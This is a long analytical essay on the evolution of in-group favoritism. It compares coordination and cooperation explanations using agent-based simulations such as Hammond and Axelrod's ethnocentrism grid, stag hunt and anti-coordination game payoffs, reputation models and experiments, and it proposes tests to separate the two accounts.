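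Cooperation then fell slightly, from about 95.5 to 91.5 percent of choices, even though humanitarians, who help everybody, were now winning. Selfish agents had become about five times as common, and they refused more help than the humanitarians added by helping other colors. So suppressing selfish agents seems to affect the level of cooperation, even if it doesn't explain why ethnocentrics beat humanitarians. Kaznatcheev thinks the charge is more relevant to simple organisms than to people, who can already tell groups apart.

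### Neighbors as relatives

The main criticism of the model is that agents who appear to favor their group are really favoring their family. Children live beside their parents and copy their color, so a neighbor of the same color is usually a relative.

Axelrod and colleagues present their own variant in just these terms, as a case of kin selection, in which help evolves because relatives tend to carry the same inherited traits. They start from Hamilton's rule, which holds that selection favors helping when

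*rb* − *c* > 0

where *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of helping and *r* is relatedness. Here *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same trait for helping. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping pays if *r* is greater than one third.

In the simulation, *r* started at zero because the first agents were random and randomly placed. After 25 generations, it had risen to 0.626 between neighbors of the same color but was still close to zero between neighbors of different colors. Helping one's own color was then well worthwhile, but helping others was not. By period 2,000, *r* between neighbors of the same color had dropped to 0.328, almost exactly the break-even point.

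Axelrod and colleagues attribute the drop to the clusters growing. Agents deep inside a cluster receive the most help and have the most children, and in a large cluster those children often have to settle some distance from their parents. Neighbors therefore become less closely related, which stops agents that help their own color from taking over completely.

Reruns of the 2006 model that recorded ancestry give a simpler measure. Counting two agents as kin if they descend from the same immigrant, 89 percent of neighbors with the same color are kin. Color also excludes very few relatives, since 95 percent of neighboring kin share it. (These percentages are much higher than 0.328 because they count common descent, while *r* compares the helping trait with its average in a population where most agents already have it.)

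An ethnocentric on this grid therefore gives up nothing to help unrelated agents and almost never refuses a relative by mistake. That advantage disappears if colors mutate more often. When 30 percent of children get a new color, humanitarians overtake ethnocentrics because color no longer identifies relatives well enough.

With random partners, ethnocentrics fall to 23 percent of the population if each agent starts one interaction per period, and to 10 percent if it starts four. Even the 23 percent is not evidence that favoritism works, because ethnocentrics lose less simply by helping fewer partners. With four colors, they help about a quarter of their partners, while agents who help only other colors help about three quarters. With two colors, both groups help about half of their partners, and both end up at around 15 percent of the population. Agents who help no one do far better than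 either group.

Ethnocentrics also lose to agents who can recognize kin directly. When the same grid includes agents who help only descendants of their own immigrant ancestor, those agents make up 76 percent of the population and ethnocentrics 16 percent. The gap narrows as the number of colors increases, and with 36 colors it falls below 10 percentage points. Nearly every immigrant family then has its own color, so helping one's color usually means helping one's kin.

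A last test removes the grid and pairs agents at random. Agents who help only kin then make up 39 percent of the population, selfish agents 36 percent, and ethnocentrics 12 percent. When births and deaths are ten times rarer, so that agents interact many more times in a lifetime, kin helpers rise to 64 percent and ethnocentrics fall to 4 percent. Recognizing color, unlike recognizing kin, is useful only where neighborhoods have already made color a sign of kinship.

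An agent still does better by refusing to help in any single meeting on the grid. But an agent that inherits a helping rule will usually have neighbors that inherited it too, so over a lifetime helpers receive more help than selfish agents and do better on average.

### Changing the map

*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch 2015) found that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. Hammond and Axelrod's figures at the standard cost of helping show the same pattern, though the difference is only about 1 percentage point. At a higher cost, their figures show the opposite, with 56 percent cooperation when colors are visible and 14 percent when they are not, so Bausch's finding cannot hold for every cost. It does show that the prevalence of ethnocentric agents is not evidence that cooperation depended on them.

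Bausch also found that small changes in where children settle greatly affect how likely ethnocentrism is to evolve. Bausch argues that ethnocentrism depends on agents being very likely to interact with close relatives, and that local interaction alone is not enough.

The variant by Axelrod and colleagues shows how sensitive the model is. Help has the same cost and benefit as in the 2006 simulation, but after births, random deaths bring the population back to 2,000, and the surviving children settle as close to their parents as they can. Agents cooperated in 91 percent of interactions when they could tell four colors apart, but in only 15.6 percent when all colors looked alike. The corresponding figures in the 2006 model were 74 and 75 percent. The mutation rate also differed, so geography may not explain the whole contrast, but how much colors contribute clearly depends on details that have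 no obvious counterpart in human society.

Crowding matters for the same reason. With 20 percent of the cells empty, 77 percent of agents in the variant were ethnocentric. Halving the empty space forced children to settle farther away, and both the share of ethnocentrics and the rate of cooperation fell to about 60 percent. When either settlement or interaction was random, fewer than 2 percent of agents were ethnocentric and almost nobody cooperated.

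Neighborhood size has a similar effect in the 2006 model. Ethnocentrics do best when each agent has six neighbors, but only tie with selfish agents when each has sixteen. A person who regularly deals with more than a couple of dozen others is outside the range in which the strategy succeeds.

*Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks* (2009) raises a related objection, that real networks of contacts are mostly uneven, unlike a square grid. It moves the model to networks in which a few agents have a great many contacts, and finds that the spread of favoritism depends heavily on the network's shape.

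### From the grid to people

Defenders of the model can point out that limited movement is common in nature. Many animals live near where they were born, and early humans probably moved around much less than people do now. Even today, people tend to befriend those who live nearby. The model's agents also only have to tell two kinds of partner apart and act accordingly, so Kaznatcheev and Shultz treat the model as relevant to ants and microbes as well as to people.

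This is a good defense of local interaction, but the model depends on neighbors having inherited the same rule for helping, and living near people doesn't guarantee that. Meeting one's own color more often than by chance isn't enough either. If agents have no fixed neighbors but choose partners so that about half share their color, ethnocentrics make up only 16 percent of the population and selfish agents 63 percent. The extra meetings are with agents of the same color, and under these conditions color does little to predict who will help.

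The grain trader could fit the model if she dealt mostly with cousins who had learned from the same grandparents to help people with their accent. Refusing credit to people with other accents would then spare her some losses and rarely hurt a relative. At a large market, she meets strangers who share only her accent, so she is more like the agents with random partners, among whom selfishness prevails. Hammond and Axelrod's simulation supports the claim that discriminating by color can benefit agents whose neighbors are mostly kin, and that it can sustain cooperation where helping is a large sacrifice. It does not show that discriminating benefits agents among strangers.

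Something other than kinship might keep helpers together. In *Intra-generational cultural evolution and ethnocentrism*, Hales and Edmonds (2018) describe a model with no grid, births or deaths. Each agent has a fixed ethnic marker, a cultural tag it can change (comparable to a style of dress), and a rule for deciding which of the two defines its in-group. Agents prefer to deal with their in-group. From time to time, each agent compares itself with another and, if the other is doing better, copies everything about it except the ethnic marker.

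Most agents in this model come to define their group by the changeable tag, and agents of different ethnicities help each other. In some periods, however, agents discriminate by tag and ethnicity combined. Ethnocentrism can therefore appear within a generation and without relatives living side by side, but it does so only occasionally.

Hales and Edmonds acknowledge that the result depends on agents copying all of a successful individual's traits. If agents could copy only the traits that benefited them, cooperation would be unlikely to emerge. Someone who copied a prosperous neighbor's dress but not her generosity would be the cheater McElreath and colleagues had in mind.

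## Which games make strangers favor their own group

In the simulations behind the cooperation account, favoritism in the prisoner's dilemma depends on something, usually kinship, that keeps helpers near other helpers. Fredrik Jansson's *What games support the evolution of an ingroup bias?* (2015) keeps the arbitrary groups, makes the agents strangers and varies the game. As Jansson summarizes in Atlas of Science's *What situations breed ingroup favouritism?*, favoritism among strangers does not evolve in the prisoner's dilemma but does evolve in coordination games, above all stag hunts, and in anti-coordination games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of what the partner does.

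A marker can only help an agent guess what a partner will do, and the guess is useful only if the agent's best action depends on it. In two of the four kinds of game that Jansson compares, it doesn't:

| | Best reply to a partner who helps | Best reply to a partner who refuses | Favoritism among strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Refuse | Refuse | No |
| **Harmony game** | Help | Help | No |
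| **Coordination game** | Help | Refuse | Yes, most in stag hunts |
| **Anti-coordination game** | Refuse | Help | Yes |

("Help" and "refuse" are loose labels here. In a pure coordination game they are just two conventions.)

Jansson's examples of coordination are which side of the road to drive on and whether to talk to strangers on a bus. If another passenger seems to belong to my group, I have some idea whether she would welcome a chat. If she doesn't seem to belong, I will probably keep quiet, even if we would both have liked to talk. The bus example is close to a stag hunt, since silence is safe and talking is better only if the other person wants to talk too.

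Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, use a stag hunt in which two players who both hunt stag get 150 Swedish kronor each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare always pays 100, so stag is the better choice if the partner's chance of hunting stag is above two thirds. Someone who expects 80 percent of insiders and 50 percent of outsiders to hunt stag can expect 120 kronor from hunting stag when paired with an insider and 75 when paired with an outsider, so she should hunt stag only with insiders.

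These payoffs also suggest why trust grows more easily within a group than between groups. Suppose 70 percent of a group hunt stag when they meet insiders. They average 105 kronor, the hare hunters get 100, and stag hunting spreads. Now suppose 70 percent of the group also hunt stag when they meet outsiders, but only half of the outsiders do the same. The group's stag hunters average 75, which is 25 less than they would get from hunting hare, while an outsider would gain only 5 by switching to stag. If people copy whoever earns more, the first group will give up on stag faster than the second takes it up, and both will end up hunting hare. Trust between groups is harder to build because both populations have to pass the threshold, and at about the same time.

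Anti-coordination works differently. Jansson's example is the last piece of cake, and the following payoffs fit it. If both people offer it to each other they share it, and if both grab it they quarrel:

| | Partner offers | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | 2 | 1 |
| **Take** | 3 | 0 |

Two groups can use their markers to decide who gets the cake. Suppose members of group X always take it when they meet members of group Y, who always offer it. Each X then earns 3 and each Y earns 1, and nobody gains by changing alone. At a party of only Xs, everyone has the same marker, so they can't use it to decide who takes the cake. They end up offering about half the time, where offering and taking earn the same, and they average 1.5. An X therefore offers cake to other Xs about half the time but never to Ys.

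That is favoritism in Jansson's sense, but a Y does the reverse, offering to insiders half the time and to outsiders always. With these payoffs and groups of equal size, the two biases cancel out. People favor insiders on average if X's higher earnings bring it more members, or if quarrels are worse. For instance, if each person lost 1 in a quarrel, insiders would offer to each other two thirds of the time. An X also earns twice as much from an outsider as from an insider, so she would rather eat with an outsider even though she treats insiders better.

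### Changing the game on the grid

Kaznatcheev reached what looks like a different conclusion in 2010, when he ran other games on Hammond and Axelrod's grid. The reason for trying them, according to Kaznatcheev and Shultz in *Evolution of ethnocentrism with minimal cognition in a spatially structured population*, is that biologists find it hard to establish even the order of the payoffs in a natural interaction, and a stag hunt or an anti-coordination game often describes it better than a prisoner's dilemma.

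Kaznatcheev compared the games by fixing the payoff for mutual help at 1 and for mutual refusal at 0. Two numbers then describe each game. *V* is what an agent gets by refusing a partner who helps, and *U* is what an agent gets by helping a partner who refuses. The prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 has *V* = 1.5 and *U* = −0.5. The cake game has *V* = 1.5 and *U* = 0.5, and Jansson and Eriksson's stag hunt has *V* = 0 and *U* = −2.

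Ethnocentrism was robust across games as long as *V* is greater than *U*, meaning that an agent who refuses to help a helper gets a higher payoff than the helper. This condition comes from the border between two colors, where an ethnocentric agent facing a humanitarian of another color gets *V* and the humanitarian gets *U*. Each gets 1 from every neighbor on its own side, so the ethnocentric agent is more likely to reproduce whenever *V* exceeds *U*. All three games meet the condition, although their best replies are quite different.

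This comparison excludes pure coordination games. When sacks and baskets are equally good, no outcome counts as mutual help, so the scale from 0 to 1 cannot be set up. Kaznatcheev's result is therefore about helping in various games and has little bearing on the conventions McElreath and colleagues had in mind.

In the prisoner's dilemma, favoritism succeeds on the grid but fails among Jansson's strangers. The results differ because children on the grid settle beside their parents, which can raise relatedness (*r*) between neighbors of the same color above the one third that Hamilton's rule requires in this dilemma. Among strangers, *r* is zero and helping loses 1.

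In a stag hunt, agents who expect their partners to cooperate can do well by cooperating even when *r* is zero. Local reproduction makes cooperation advantageous in the dilemma, as the payoffs already do in the stag hunt. Ethnocentrism survives across games on the grid, but this is not separate evidence about strangers, because nearly all the agents that receive help there are relatives.

The two results also differ for harmony games in which *V* is greater than *U*, such as *V* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.2. Helping is always the best reply in these games, so Jansson's strangers have no reason to use markers. On the grid, an ethnocentric agent that refuses to help a humanitarian of another color gives up 0.2 but deprives the humanitarian of 0.8, and the two compete for the same empty cells.

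### How a fine changes the dilemma

People can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Jansson and Eriksson mention two ways this can happen: caring about the partner's payoff and meeting the same partner repeatedly. Suppose, for example, that after each round there is a three in four chance of another, so that a pair plays four rounds on average. Two people who start by helping and then copy each other's last move earn an average of 8 each. Someone who never helps gets 3 from such a partner in the first round and nothing afterward. Helping is now the best reply to a conditional helper, but refusing is still the best reply to someone who never helps.

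Repetition is of no use to strangers who meet once, but punishment can work in a single meeting. Suppose that everyone who helps also imposes a fine of 2 on a partner who refuses. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the payoffs become:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 1 | 0 |

The fine lowers the payoff from refusing a helper from 3 to 1, which is less than the 2 from helping. Refusing is still the best reply to someone who refuses, because refusers don't fine anybody. If *p* is the chance that the partner helps, helping earns 3*p* − 1 on average and refusing earns *p*, so helping is better when *p* is above one half. In general, the fine has to be larger than the cost of helping, and helping is better when the share of helpers exceeds that cost divided by the fine. With a fine of 4, helping would be better once more than a quarter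 of players help.

A group marker, such as an accent, is now useful. Suppose 90 percent of people with the grain trader's accent help others and fine those who refuse, while only 10 percent of other people do. With an insider, she earns 1.7 by helping and 0.9 by refusing. With an outsider, she earns −0.7 by helping and 0.1 by refusing. She therefore does best by giving credit only to her own group, even if she feels no goodwill toward them.

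The accent guides a player's decision to help, but fines sustain the helping. Without fines, refusing yields 1 more than helping, whatever the partner's accent, and McElreath and colleagues expect cheaters to take over in that situation. Fines also give an outsider who fakes the accent a reason to follow the group's rule, since she gets 1 if she refuses to help a helper who fines her, but 2 if she helps. Faking the accent may still be worthwhile.

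This explanation leaves out two things. First, fining people usually costs something. If each fine cost the helper 0.5, the share of helpers needed would rise from 50 to 60 percent, and whenever refusers were around, helpers who left the fining to others would do slightly better than those who fined. Second, fines can enforce almost any rule, including a rule to help everybody. Explaining why the rule covers only group members requires a further assumption, either that people punish only on behalf of insiders or that different groups enforce different rules.

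### Favors returned by the group

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed in 1999 that people who help a member of their group expect help later from another member, who may be a stranger to both. The researchers called this theory bounded generalized reciprocity because anyone in the group may return the favor, but outsiders are not expected to.

In the theory Imagawa et al. (2026) describe, a member who refuses to help an insider risks her reputation and, with it, later favors. In the extreme case, the group expels her. She runs no such risk when she refuses an outsider. The loss of reputation acts like a fine that is easy to impose, because members punish her by withholding help they would otherwise have given. If a favor takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient, helping leaves her better off as long as refusing would lower her chance of receiving one later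 favor by more than a third.

On this theory, people developed a "group heuristic" through a history of living in such groups: a habit of cooperating with insiders without working out whether they will benefit. They may follow it even in a single anonymous meeting where they would earn more by refusing to cooperate. This habit would explain favoritism in minimal groups.

Under Yamagishi's theory, someone helps an insider in a prisoner's dilemma only if she sees the situation as a kind of stag hunt, in which she wants to help if her partner helps too, and expects that her partner will help. If only she knows that they share a group, she has no reason to think her partner will treat her as an insider, and experiments by Jin and Yamagishi in 1997 found no significant favoritism in that case. The theory also predicts that people will treat outsiders and strangers whose group is unknown alike,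 since neither belongs to the system.

In this theory, costly help circulates among insiders, as in the cooperation account, and players act on what they expect of a partner, as in the coordination account. It is still an account of cooperation in a dilemma, because people expect insiders to help. An insider who couldn't be relied on to return favors would be a poor partner even if she measured grain the right way.

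Reputation can produce favoritism even among agents who ignore group membership, according to a formal model in Nakamura and Masuda's *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012). Members of each group share records of everyone's reputation with one another but not with other groups, and agents help anyone whose reputation is good in their own group's records. Earlier models produced favoritism by assuming a double standard, such as counting help to an insider as good and the same help to an outsider as bad.

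Under one of the rules they studied, often called stern judging, it is good to help people with good reputations and refuse people with bad ones, and bad to do the opposite. If everyone consults the same records, this rule keeps cooperation close to perfect. But suppose group A mistakenly records a woman as bad while group B records her as good. If a member of A refuses to help her, A considers him good and B considers him bad, so the groups now disagree about him too. These disagreements multiply until each group is as likely to consider an outsider bad as good. Agents then help insiders almost always and outsiders half the time.

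Whether this arrangement lasts depends on how often people deal with insiders. According to Nakamura and Masuda's formula, agents who never help anyone cannot invade a population of ten groups if half of all meetings are within a group and the benefit of help is at least about twice its cost. If people meet at random, the benefit has to be more than 5.5 times the cost.

### Outsiders who are hard to tell apart

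Marcel Montrey and Thomas Shultz's *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* proposed another way favoritism can arise, without reputations or natural selection. People tend to see outsiders as more alike than insiders, which psychologists call outgroup homogeneity bias. In the model, this bias alone is enough to divide a population.

The model has 1,000 agents in two groups, which are assigned at random. Each agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, against the same ten neighbors. From experience, it estimates the chance that a neighbor helps when the agent itself helps (*p*) and when the agent refuses (*q*). It helps if

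3*p* − 1 > 3*q*

or, in other words, if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one third. Players choose at the same time, so an agent's choice can't affect its partner's choice in that round. Over many rounds, though, partners do respond to how an agent has treated them, and the two estimates move apart.

Each estimate starts at one half, so everyone refuses at first. An agent whose neighbor keeps refusing lowers *q* to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. After five refusals *q* is 1/7, which makes the gap wide enough for the agent to try helping. When agents can tell all their neighbors apart, this raises cooperation to about 84 percent, equally within and between groups.

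Montrey and Shultz then made agents keep one shared record for all outsiders. About five of an agent's ten neighbors are outsiders, so the agent can now observe five refusals in a single round of meetings. Cooperation with outsiders therefore rises faster at first than cooperation with insiders, but then it collapses.

When an insider refuses to help, the agent lowers its opinion of that neighbor and stops helping them until the two re-establish cooperation. When an outsider refuses, the agent cannot tell which outsider it was, so it lowers its opinion of the whole group and begins to refuse other outsiders who had been helping. Those outsiders see the refusal as unprovoked and retaliate against the agent's whole group. Initial refusals keep occurring because agents occasionally make mistakes and because newcomers, who replace 1 percent of the population in each period, start out by refusing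 everyone.

Favoritism shrinks when the recipient gains more from help relative to what the helper gives up. It also shrinks when there are more groups, because fewer of an agent's neighbors share a record. Giving each agent fewer neighbors also reduces favoritism when there are 20 groups, but makes little difference when there are two. Cooperation between two groups fails even when each agent has only three neighbors.

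The agents in this model are as selfish as the grain trader in the coordination model, and they favor insiders because they expect a better response from them. But the response they expect is help in a dilemma, as in the cooperation account. At the start, the markers are unrelated to anyone's habits. They come to predict who will help only because agents treat everyone with the same marker as a single person.

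This plausibly explains how two neighboring communities could fall out after a few bad deals. It is less convincing for minimal groups, although Montrey and Shultz apply it to them. Their agents favor insiders only after repeated dealings with neighbors they can recognize, and an agent with no experience refuses both groups equally. People who have just received an arbitrary label and play once with an anonymous partner have no records of past dealings to confuse, so any favoritism they show must have come from outside the game.

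## Predictions that separate the two explanations

Agents may favor their own group because its members share their conventions or are their relatives, because someone will fine them if they don't, or because outsiders all look alike to them. A researcher who sees only the favoritism cannot tell which of these reasons explains it.

Suppose the grain trader behaves as if a deal with an insider were worth 0.40 more to her than a deal with an outsider. Shared conventions could explain the whole difference if a match adds 0.5 to a deal and she expects to match with 90 percent of insiders and 10 percent of outsiders, since 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40. Goodwill could also explain all of it if she expects to match equally often with both groups but gets extra satisfaction worth 0.40 from dealing with her own. A mixture could too, with 0.20 from each. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, a paper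 on how economists identify the source of discrimination, calls the set of all such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. Every point on the curve produces the same behavior, so observing more of her trades would not show which combination is correct.

Her expectations may also be wrong. If half of each group uses sacks, a researcher who checks will find that accents don't predict who uses them, and may conclude that she simply likes her own people. But she might stop favoring them if she saw the figures. Fewer than 7 percent of the economics papers that *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reviews considered mistaken beliefs.

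Comparing behavior in two games can narrow the possible explanations for favoritism. *Discrimination in a Segmented Society* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used a trust game to study Israeli Jews and found systematic mistrust of men of Eastern origin. A dictator game, where expectations about the other player should not matter, indicated that the mistrust came from mistaken stereotypes and not from a taste for discrimination. But this result doesn't decide between coordination and cooperation, because an investor in a trust game is worried about whether the other person will help by returning money. A decisive test has to change something that affects favoritism under one explanation but not the other.

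### One outsider in two games

In the coordination game, when the trader knows a partner only by accent, a deal with an insider is worth 1.45 to her and a deal with an outsider is worth 1.05. If she learns that a particular outsider uses baskets, and she owns a basket, she can bring it and they will match for certain, so the deal is worth 1.5. He is then a slightly better partner than the insider, with whom she still has a 10 percent chance of a mismatch.

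If 90 percent of people with his accent use baskets, she can bring a basket whenever she hears that accent, even if she doesn't know the speaker. Outsiders are then worth 1.45 to her, the same as insiders.

Suppose that in the dilemma, where help is again worth 3 and costs 1, the trader follows the ethnocentric rule from the simulations. She earns 2 with an insider who does the same and 0 with an outsider who helps only his own group. Learning the outsider's rule doesn't change this gap. If she helped him, she would get −1, because he would still refuse to help her. She also can't switch to his rule, because she too already helps only her own group.

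In the cooperation dilemma, the trader refuses to help an outsider who helps everyone, even though he is worth more to her than an insider. She earns 3 by refusing and would earn 2 by helping, while her refusal leaves him with −1. In the coordination game, the comparable outsider owns both measures and brings sacks when he deals with her, and they each earn 1.5.

### What each account predicts

These cases suggest six things for an experimenter to change. The table gives the predictions of each account in its simple form, for people who meet once and whom nobody can punish:

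| What changes | Coordination account | Cooperation account |
|---|---|---|
| **The game** | Favoritism where matching pays, none in a dictator game | Favoritism where help is costly, none in a pure coordination game |
| **Partner's convention becomes known** | Favoritism disappears if the player can follow it | Favoritism remains |
| **Cost of helping** | No costly help for anyone | Help for insiders until the cost is too high |
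| **Partner cannot see the player's marker** | No change if partners have fixed habits | Less favoritism if it rests on expected favors, no change if it is a fixed rule |
| **Player chooses partners, or only actions** | Favoritism in choosing partners, no worse treatment of assigned outsiders | Less help for assigned outsiders, but generous outsiders are welcome partners |
| **Unlabeled stranger replaces outsider** | Stranger treated better than an outsider | Stranger treated like an outsider |

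The best pair of games to compare is a dictator game and a pure coordination game with two equally good conventions. A dictator doesn't need to match anyone else's choice, so larger gifts to insiders would count against the coordination explanation. Favoritism in the coordination game but not in the dictator game or a cooperation dilemma would count against the cooperation explanation.

Comparing a dictator game with a dilemma is less useful for separating the two explanations. *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a meta-analysis, found favoritism of 0.19 standard deviations in situations like the dictator game and 0.42 in situations where players depend on each other, such as social dilemmas. The difference suggests that players' expectations of each other matter. But this fits both explanations, because players in a dilemma also have expectations about whether others will help.

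Varying the game also assumes that people play the game they are given, but some may treat a dilemma as a stag hunt. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa et al., 2026) used an actual stag hunt, so it did not have to assume that people made this change. This makes it a cleaner study of expectations, but it doesn't separate the two explanations, because both allow for people trusting insiders more than outsiders in a stag hunt.

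### Known conventions and the price of switching

It would be evidence against the coordination account if people avoided an outsider whose convention they knew and could follow without any loss. A stricter test is to have people choose between an outsider who shares their convention and an insider who doesn't. If the trader can only use sacks, an outsider known to use sacks is worth 1.5 to her and an insider known to use baskets is worth 1, so the coordination account predicts that she will choose the outsider.

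This assumes the trader loses nothing by switching to baskets. If switching reduces her payoff by *k*, a known basket user is worth 1.5 − *k* to her, which is less than an insider's 1.45 once *k* exceeds 0.05. Even a slight inconvenience could therefore preserve a preference for insiders that has nothing to do with loyalty. Her partner must also keep to his own convention. If she brings baskets to match him while he brings sacks to match her, they fail to coordinate because each knew the other's habit.

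The cooperation account would have trouble explaining a player who, in a single anonymous meeting, learns that an outsider helps everyone and then helps that outsider as readily as an insider. This evidence would be weaker than it looks, because many people return kindness to anybody. The player might have a general sense of fairness that overrides her favoritism only when she is sure of her partner.

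In both games the player also has to believe what the experimenter tells her. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* examines three ways to separate the sources of discrimination: varying how much people know, asking what they believe, and giving them accurate information. An experimenter who reveals a partner's convention should combine the last two by then asking the player what she expects him to do.

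### Paying for an insider's company

Both accounts allow the trader to pay something to favor an insider, but for different reasons. On the coordination account, she pays for a better chance of a match. With the 90 and 10 percent figures, she should give up as much as 0.40 to deal with an insider instead of an outsider. With 60 and 40 percent, she should give up no more than 0.10, and if accents carried no information, she should pay nothing. She should never pay merely to make an insider better off.

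In some sessions of their experiment with circles and triangles, Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008, *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*) charged players 1 point if they asked for a partner with their own shape and got one. In one version, a match paid 21 points and a mismatch paid 1, so the fee was worth paying only if a partner with the same shape raised a player's chance of a match by more than 5 percentage points.

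The fee also solved a problem with the same researchers' earlier sessions, in which asking was free. When the experimenters assigned shapes at random, about half of the requests were still for a partner with the same shape. That could mean that the players didn't care, or that many of them preferred their own shape. A fee helps distinguish these possibilities because only players who care will keep paying it.

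If people gave up their own money for anonymous insiders but not for outsiders, that would count against the coordination account, and more so the larger the sum. Evidence that favoritism vanishes as soon as it requires any sacrifice would count against the cooperation account, since help for insiders persisted in Hammond and Axelrod's simulations even when it substantially reduced the helper's chance of reproducing.

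### Hidden markers

Suppose the trader can hear her partner's accent but he cannot hear hers. In the 2003 model by McElreath and colleagues, this doesn't change her choice, because his accent still predicts his habit, which he follows with everyone. An ethnocentric agent in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation would also behave the same way, since its rule depends only on the other agent's color. But under Yamagishi's theory, people help insiders because they expect favors from the group, so she should lose interest in helping a man who can't tell that she belongs to it.

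The evidence so far suggests that agents favor their own group because they expect favors from its members, rather than because they follow a fixed rule. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* reports stronger favoritism when both players know that they share a group than when only one does. This result is better evidence about which version of the cooperation account is right than about whether the coordination account is wrong.

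A pure coordination game would be more informative, but the interpretation would depend on how partners choose a convention. If favoritism disappeared when the partner couldn't see the player's marker, that would be evidence against a model in which partners follow fixed habits. The same result would be expected if partners chose a convention to suit whomever they met, because a partner who can't hear the trader's accent doesn't know which measure to bring.

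Hiding everyone's markers can also change which conventions people follow. According to *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies*, people without such signals may each follow the convention they like best and fail to coordinate when they meet someone different. Or one convention may take over, so that minority members follow it even among themselves, although they would prefer another. An experimenter who counted only failed deals would miss this second outcome.

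### Choosing partners and treating them

In the simple coordination model, agents favor their own group only in choosing partners. If the experimenter assigns the trader an outsider, she brings sacks, as she would to anyone. If she can switch, she may bring him a basket, which treats him differently but no worse. Evidence that agents systematically treat assigned outsiders worse would therefore count against the coordination account.

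The cooperation account predicts that people treat assigned outsiders worse than insiders. When players can choose their partners, however, it doesn't always predict that they choose insiders. If a share *s* of outsiders help everyone and the rest help only their own group, an ethnocentric player earns 3*s* on average from an outsider and 2 from an insider, so she should choose outsiders when *s* is more than two thirds. This account would find it hard to explain people who still chose insiders in that case. It would also find it hard to explain people who favored insiders when choosing partners but helped assigned outsiders as much as insiders.

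Choosing insiders is otherwise weak evidence, because both accounts usually predict it. It is even weaker outside the laboratory, where people have other reasons to seek or avoid contact, as Bunce and McElreath point out. If the trader goes to outsiders for salt, her choice doesn't show how she would weigh accents if everything else were equal.

### Outsiders and unlabeled strangers

Favoritism can mean treating insiders especially well or outsiders especially badly. *Discrimination and Nepotism* (Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven, 2002) separated the two by comparing how people in Belgium and Israel treated members of each group with how they treated people whose group they didn't know.

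On the coordination account, an unlabeled stranger could be either an insider or an outsider. If the two groups are equally large, the stranger has a 50 percent chance of sharing the trader's convention and is worth 1.25 on average, halfway between 1.05 for an outsider and 1.45 for an insider. Yamagishi's theory predicts that agents treat strangers the same as outsiders. If agents do so, that would count against the coordination account, whereas treating strangers clearly better than outsiders would count against Yamagishi's version of the cooperation account.

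The size of the groups affects how well this works. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma with a compatriot, a person from one of 16 other nations, or someone whose nationality they didn't know. They attribute the favoritism to favoring compatriots, not to disfavoring foreigners. But if a player thought the stranger equally likely to come from any of the 17 nations, the trader's figures would make the stranger worth 1.07, hardly more than an outsider's 1.05, so both accounts would predict nearly the same thing.

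In a study with only two groups, Imagawa and colleagues told 287 people in Japan that they belonged to a group of admirers of the painter Paul Klee. In a stag hunt, 78 percent of them chose the cooperative action with a fellow member, 71 percent with a stranger and 66 percent with an admirer of Kandinsky. The researchers had expected no difference between strangers and Kandinsky admirers. They write that existing theories cannot explain the difference they found, but that it may be due to chance.

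The figure for strangers is close to 72 percent, the midpoint of the other two. We would expect roughly that if people treated a stranger as equally likely to be an insider or an outsider. But the coordination account doesn't quite predict this, because neither player knew the other's group in these rounds. Even if the stranger was an insider, he had no reason to treat the player as one of his own. The equal-odds explanation works only if people think insiders are more cooperative in general.

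Goodwill could also lead people to treat strangers better than outsiders but worse than insiders. Someone who would give an insider four coins and an outsider two might well give three to a person who could be either. The comparison is therefore good evidence against the idea that everyone outside the group counts the same, but it can't show that conventions are the reason.

### When a preference spills over

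All these tests assume that people respond to the situation in front of them. Efferson and colleagues suggest that if shared markers were often useful in past societies, people may have acquired a fairly inflexible preference for others like themselves. A preference that evolved for coordination could then appear in a dictator game, where there is nothing to coordinate.

Spillover would let the coordination account explain almost any result, unless its defenders say how large the spillover should be. If the trader carries her 0.40 preference into other situations as a warm feeling of the same size, she would give up 0.30 to do an insider a favor, but not 1. A spillover of this size could therefore explain small sacrifices for insiders but not large ones. But the model doesn't require the feeling to stay the same size.

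Experimenters could test for spillover directly by letting markers come to predict conventions in some sessions, reassigning the markers at random in others, and then having everyone play a dictator game. If players from the first set of sessions favored people with their own marker more than players from the second set did, experience of coordination would have produced the extra generosity. Equal favoritism in both sets would point to a habit players brought with them, though its origin would remain unknown.

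Spillover can also go the other way. Loyalty that evolved to direct help toward group members can make people prefer insiders even when they only need to coordinate. In some sessions, Efferson and colleagues charged players for a partner with the same shape. When shapes had not become good predictors of behavior in these sessions, 15 to 25 percent of players still asked for a same-shape partner in later rounds. This modest preference could have come from spillover in either direction.

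### When groups enforce their rules

Punishment can turn a dilemma into a coordination game, as *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* also notes, so it makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

Suppose two villages each fine any member who refuses credit to another member. A trader in one village lends to insiders at a cost to herself and refuses outsiders, and learning the other village's rule doesn't change what she does. Her behavior would match the cooperation column of the table in nearly every row, even if she were only following a local convention to avoid a fine. To test her motive, an experimenter would have to let her choose where nobody could fine her or hear what she did. If she stopped helping insiders, enforcement was sustaining the help. If she continued, she might care about them, or she might be following a habit formed where fines were common.

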